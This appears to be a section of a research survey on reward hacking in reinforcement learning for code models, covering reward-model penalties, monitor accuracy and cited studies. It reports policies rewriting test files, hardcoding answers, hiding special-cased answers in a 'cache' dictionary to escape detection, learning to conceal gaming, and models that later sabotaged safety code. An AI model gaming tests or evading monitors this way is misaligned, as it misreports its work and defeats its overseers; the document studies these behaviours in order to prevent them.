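Exploits should come from more than one policy. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports how often monitors caught several models, after reinforcement learning, gaming coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A Claude Haiku 4.5 monitor that couldn't see the models' reasoning caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b, but only 61% of those by models that had first been trained to follow a set of rules. Most of this gap arose because the two groups gamed different tasks. A reward model's results could also depend on which tasks were gamed,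 so they need to be separated by task.

A second test set would contain correct code that looks unusual, such as complete lookup tables, recursive base cases and caches that the program fills itself. A reward model that penalizes any stored value would do well on the exploits but would also give these correct programs low scores. The hardest comparison would pair such a program with an exploit for the same task, so that both contain stored values but only one is correct.

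A third set should contain ordinary mistakes that pass the visible tests, and could include the real bugs among Zhang's false positives on MBPP. If training on injected bugs helped the reward model catch these mistakes but not the exploits, it would have learned to find subtle faults without learning to recognise special-casing.

It would also help to leave one mutation operator, such as deleting checks, out of training and test on it separately. If the reward model failed on those mutants as well as on exploits, it would have learned only the edits it had seen, and more varied bugs might fix that. If it handled those mutants well but still gave exploits high scores, adding more kinds of ordinary bugs would probably not be enough, and the developer would need to train on programs that special-case the tests.

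## Training a policy against a reward model that penalises test gaming

Researchers usually test a reward model on programs they collected beforehand. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new programs, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model can rank 95% of test pairs correctly and still fail in training, because the updates reinforce any program it overrates. Rare exploits may also become more common. If a policy writes 256 programs per step and one in a thousand contains a high-scoring exploit, the exploit appears about once every four steps, and each appearance makes the next more likely.

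### Why picking the best program isn't enough

Best-of-N sampling tests only whether the highest-scoring program is correct, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every program in the group. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran into this difference in *SWE-RM* while training reward models for agents that repair real software projects. Two early versions improved results by similar amounts, 4.7% and 4.5%, when used to pick the best candidate. When they were used as rewards, training with one improved steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

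The two models' AUCs differed by 0.095, and the successful one was also three times better calibrated. If scores between 0 and 1 are well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are correct. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group attempts by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct attempts in each group, and average the gaps.

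In the made-up example below, two reward models score the same four programs. Both give the highest score to a correct program, so best-of-N sampling would pick a correct program with either model. The advantages come from the GRPO formula, which subtracts the group's mean score from each program's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so they also depend on the lower scores.

| Program | Score from model A | Advantage | Score from model B | Advantage |
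|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.57 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.39 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

With model B, the update makes a wrong program more likely and a correct one much less likely.

Subtracting the mean removes some calibration errors, such as every score being too high by the same amount. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to the test result, as Shum and colleagues did in their best setup. An attempt earned 1 + s if it passed the tests and s if it finished but failed, where s is the reward model's score from 0 to 1. The policy trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone.

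They also trained a policy on a reward model that picked the best candidate about as well but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. That policy scored between 10.0 and 21.0 on four other benchmarks, compared with 18.5 to 33.3 for training on tests alone. Because AUC and calibration were both worse, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from calibration.

CodeScaler's results support the same conclusion. Its smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, was worse than SkyworkRM, a general reward model with 8 billion, at picking the best of eight programs (38.16 against 41.17). But using it as the reward in training produced a better policy, with an average score of 35.40 against 29.33. Part of this gap came from extra checks that Zhu and colleagues applied to the code before scoring it, but with those checks SkyworkRM still reached only about 32.0.

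### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that a program earns 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing. An exploit always passes, while honest code passes with probability p. The reward model flags a share d of exploits and a share f of honest programs, and each flagged program loses c. The average rewards are

exploit: 1 − dc

honest code: p − fc

Honest work therefore pays better when

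(d − f)c > 1 − p

If the policy solves a hard task one time in five (p = 0.2), and the reward model flags 80% of exploits and 10% of honest programs, then 0.7c must exceed 1 − p = 0.8, which requires a penalty c above about 1.14. Cancelling the reward of flagged programs that pass isn't enough, because a caught exploit then earns 0, the same as an honest failure, and the one exploit in five that isn't caught still earns 1. On an easier task with p = 0.7, a penalty of 0.43 would be enough.

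The penalty can also be too large. At c = 2, honest code earns an average of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Above that, the policy would get more reward from submitting code that fails the tests but never gets flagged. The penalty in this example must therefore be between 1.14 and 2. In general, a penalty that avoids both problems exists only if d is greater than f/p, which is 0.5 here. False alarms are especially harmful on hard tasks, where p is small.

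The formula also applies to the combined reward that Shum and colleagues used, under which honest work earns a higher reward only if its average score exceeds the exploit's by more than 1 − p. At p = 0.2, the gap must exceed 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined reward can separate good passing programs from bad ones, but it can hardly give an honest attempt at a hard task a higher reward than an exploit.

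Developers can raise d by flagging programs at a higher score threshold, but this raises f too. Bradley-Terry scores also can't be compared across tasks, so a single threshold could flag most correct programs on one task and hardly any exploits on another.

### What happens when detection falls

The share d depends on which exploits the policy writes, so it can fall even if the reward model stays the same. In the table, p stays at 0.2, f at 0.1 and the penalty at 1.5.

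| Share of exploits flagged (d) | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for honest code | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | no penalty is enough |

Exploits get a higher average reward than honest code once d falls below about 0.63. Raising the penalty to offset a lower d soon takes it above 2, where honest code has a negative average reward.

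Detection falls because the policy is updated on the rewards of individual programs, not on the average reward for exploits. Suppose that four out of five exploits compare the input with the visible tests in plain `if` statements, and the reward model flags all of them. The fifth hides the stored answers in a dictionary called `cache`, like the version of `moving_average` in the previous section, and is never flagged. The average detection rate is 80%, so the first row of the table applies and exploits look unprofitable. But the `if` version earns −0.5, while the `cache` version earns 1, as much as a correct program. The policy will shift from the `if` version to the `cache` version until nearly every exploit escapes the penalty. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the `cache` version is never penalised.

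### Penalties that use the true answer

In some experiments the researchers know which programs are exploits, so they can study penalties without detection errors. One example is Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a policy can pass by rewriting the test file. Khalifa and colleagues identified exploits by checking each answer against the original problem rather than using a learned score, and they reduced the reward for a successful exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

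The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gamed the tests in over 96% of cases without a penalty. All three penalties kept gaming below 20%, and larger ones worked better. With perfect detection, d is 1 and f is 0, so the formula reduces to c > 1 − p. The smallest penalty should then be enough only if honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time. Honest performance kept improving during these runs, which lowers the penalty needed. Written instructions not to touch the tests also reduced gaming, but the stricter version reduced honest performance to zero.

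Penalising edits to a test file also reduced gaming on ordinary coding tasks, where these models game tests mostly by hardcoding answers to the visible ones. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that gamed the tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. This is transfer within the policy rather than a reward model learning to recognise a new exploit, but it suggests that a penalty can be useful without covering every form of gaming.

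Khalifa and colleagues point out that applying this penalty doesn't require knowing the right answer, because every exploit in their setup edits a file and a simple comparison would reveal the edit. The comparison would not reveal special-casing, because the stored answers are part of the solution that the policy was supposed to write.

Removing the exploits before training worked even better. When the researchers deleted the gamed solutions, about 1.2% of the total, from the policy's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, gaming stayed near zero and honest performance reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This requires checking a fixed dataset once instead of checking every new program. But filtering can't remove exploits that a policy discovers for itself. Two of the eight models in the study learned to game the tests during reinforcement learning without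 those examples, though the model used in the filtering experiment did not.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, simulated imperfect monitors by taking the true labels and making a random share of them wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, where it could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. Code that ran without a syntax or similar error earned 0.5, and passing earned another 3.

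For a monitor that is 90% accurate, the paper estimates an average reward of 0.8 for an exploit and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. An exploit earns 3.5 and loses 3 the 90% of the time it is caught. An honest attempt earns 0.5 plus 3 × 0.35, since the policy solved about 35% of problems when gaming began to rise sharply, and loses an average of 0.3 to false alarms. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for the exploit and 0.65 for the honest attempt, so the penalty should no longer be enough to discourage exploits.

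### Penalties from learned scores

Wong and colleagues then replaced the simulated monitors with two that had no access to the ground truth during training. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal states. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, which judged each answer using a general description of gaming. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

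Most of these runs still ended in gaming. Before training, both real monitors were at least as accurate as some of the simulated ones, yet simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well or better at preventing gaming, even though the arithmetic implies that exploits should still raise expected reward at 70%. Simulated monitors make random errors, which the policy can't learn to exploit, whereas a real monitor's errors follow a pattern, so training can reinforce the exploits it misses.

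The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in three of the runs that used it. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% on the same programs. A developer who checks a trained policy with a fresh judge may therefore miss many of the same exploits. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all had performed similarly beforehand.

Stronger penalties reduced gaming but caused other problems. In the strongest setting, the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight. In 40% of those runs, the policy eventually returned only incorrect programs. The arithmetic predicts a similar failure when false alarms remove the incentive for honest work, but Wong and colleagues attribute this one to the policy optimising for a lower probe score. Penalties can also teach a policy to conceal its gaming.

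Gaming was less common on easier problems, as the formula predicts. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems, where the policy initially solved 20%, ended in gaming. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only 60% of runs ended that way.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of honest rewards more directly. Their policies, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, could also rewrite the test function. Both models tried this first, mostly failed, and turned to solving the problems. When honest solutions earned too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests and learned to do it successfully. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct programs could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Gaming returned sooner at lower limits.

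They also compared two penalties based on learned judgements. For one, Claude 4.5 Haiku judged whether a program seemed to exploit the evaluator. The other used a direction in the policy's internal states associated with taking shortcuts, which the researchers found by comparing 60 pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to code. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini.

| Training | Gaming when the tests are editable | LeetCode problems solved honestly |
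|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Editable tests, judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Editable tests, shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Protected tests, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Both penalties helped a lot, but protecting the tests worked better than either. The comparison between the two penalties is weak because the paper is inconsistent about whether the judge's penalty was applied during training. Protecting the tests wouldn't stop special-casing, which the policy can write without editing anything else.

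The size of the penalty mattered here too. If a program's shortcut score was above its group's average, Wu and Tang multiplied its reward by 1 − α·σ(z), where z measures how far above average the score was. Since σ(z) is more than one half for such programs, the reward stays positive when α is 1 but turns negative when α is 2. Gaming fell from 84.0% with α at 1 to 24.9% with α at 2. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an exploit that keeps part of its reward can still earn more than an honest attempt that usually fails.

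*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known study of gaming in a company's own training setup. According to Khalifa and colleagues, its main result is that Claude models that learned to game coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. The Anthropic team reports that penalties from a preference model or a dedicated classifier can reduce or prevent this spread if the model or classifier detects the gaming reliably. Both penalties rely on learned judgements, so they depend on d staying high as the policy changes.

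### Using the learned score as the whole reward

Developers can drop the tests from the reward and use the reward model's score alone, instead of subtracting a penalty from the test result. Passing the visible tests then adds no reward, so the exploit loses its advantage of 1 − p. Training favours honest code as long as it scores higher on average than special-cased code. The policy can still exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer programs if the model scores them too highly.

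Zhu and colleagues trained policies this way with CodeScaler and compared them with policies trained on tests, using the same 24,000 problems. They evaluated both kinds of policy on four benchmarks that run the generated programs.

| Reward during training | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
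| *AceCoder*'s reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Policies trained with CodeScaler scored 1.55 and 4.23 points higher than those trained with test-based rewards, while policies trained with the two older reward models scored lower. Since the benchmarks run the finished programs, CodeScaler's score must have tracked correctness closely enough for the policy to improve. The main experiments don't measure test gaming, so they don't show whether CodeScaler penalises it.

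Adding 20,000 model-written problems without tests made the differences between the reward models clearer. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed as responses became extremely long and scores dropped. With *AceCoder*'s reward model, performance declined throughout training. Training with CodeScaler remained stable, and the policy reached a score of 39.60, about one point higher than with the original problems.

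Part of this stability came from checking that the code was valid. Zhu and colleagues accepted only a single block of code and ran it through a parser, which checks syntax without executing the code. Invalid code received a reward of 0. For valid code, they converted the raw score r to ln(1 + e^r), which is always above 0, so valid code always received a higher reward than invalid code.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows why such a check is worth having. Fetanat studied two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on the approval of a 72-billion-parameter judge and the other on tests. In the original evaluation, 0.42% of the judge-trained model's answers were invalid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers from the released model, 66.90% were invalid, mostly because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket. The judge still approved 60.56% of the invalid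 answers and 83.35% of the valid ones.

The headline score, the share of problems on which the judge approved at least one of 32 attempts, fell only slightly, from 96.67% to 93.95%. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer on 96.44% of problems, but only 28.27% had an answer that passed the tests. Some of that gap is due to the tests, many of which expect a function name that the task doesn't mention.

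Training on the judge's approval may not have caused the damage. The model trained on tests produced almost as many invalid answers (63.04%), and Fetanat couldn't rule out a fault in how the trained models were loaded. The study still shows that a learned score can stay high after most of the code stops working. The discriminator in the Stanford student project also gave a high score to meaningless text. A parser would reject the invalid answers and the meaningless text, but it would accept a special-cased program, which is valid Python.

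### Adding the policy's newest exploits to the training data

If the policy moves towards exploits that the reward model misses, the developer can add those exploits to the rejected programs and retrain the reward model. The reward model learns most from pairs containing these exploits, because the loss gives the largest weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

To collect exploits, the developer pauses training, samples programs from the current policy and runs the hidden tests on those that passed the visible ones. The developer shouldn't search only among programs the reward model scores low, since that would miss the exploits it overrates. Programs that fail a hidden test are added to the reward model's training data as rejected programs. If an exploit uses a dictionary called `cache`, some of the chosen programs should contain genuine caches, or the reward model may just learn to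 penalise the name.

The developer should keep some of the new exploits out of training to measure d, and use a set of honest programs to measure f. Retraining can shift all the scores, so the developer should also reset any penalty threshold. Older exploits should stay in the training data. If the new pairs contain only caches, the reward model may become worse at detecting `if` statements, and the policy can return to them.

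Some evidence supports mixing old and new data. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on attempts by the policy they wanted to score, by a different model, or by both. With Qwen3-Coder-Flash as the policy, the mixture gave an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 for the policy's own attempts and 0.778 for the other model's. The pattern was the same for a larger policy. The attempts were ordinary repair attempts rather than selected exploits.

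Wong and colleagues tested something closer to refreshed negatives. They trained a new probe on answers from three runs in which the policy had learned to game the tests, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in gaming. The probe also suppressed gaming in seven runs with the data in a new order, but in those runs the policy's internal states drifted about as far as they had with the original probe, which made the new probe's scores less reliable. The effect of one round of new examples may therefore not last. None of these experiments involved retraining a code reward model repeatedly while the policy kept learning, so it is unknown how often a developer would need to do this.

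The same exploits can help train the policy. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that early versions of its models often looked up published fixes instead of repairing the code. In one case, a model asked to fix a bug in the pytest library installed a newer release to read the solution. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites that step and continues from the task description. It added these examples to mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning.

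A reward model learns from rejected programs that an exploit is worse, while the policy can learn from corrected examples what to do instead. Xiaomi reports that corrected examples improved the models' behaviour but gives no figures. Developers have to make the correction clear, or the policy may learn the exploit, as in Countdown-Code.

Xiaomi also had a separate agent search the training environments for exploits. After each round, the team closed the gaps and ran the agent again, until it found no more. The agent discovered many exploits that had never appeared in training. Xiaomi still checked the policy's work regularly during reinforcement learning, since a changing policy can find exploits that the search missed. When training the reward model, a developer could also use the agent's exploits as rejected programs before the policy discovers them, provided the exploits are visible in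 the code.
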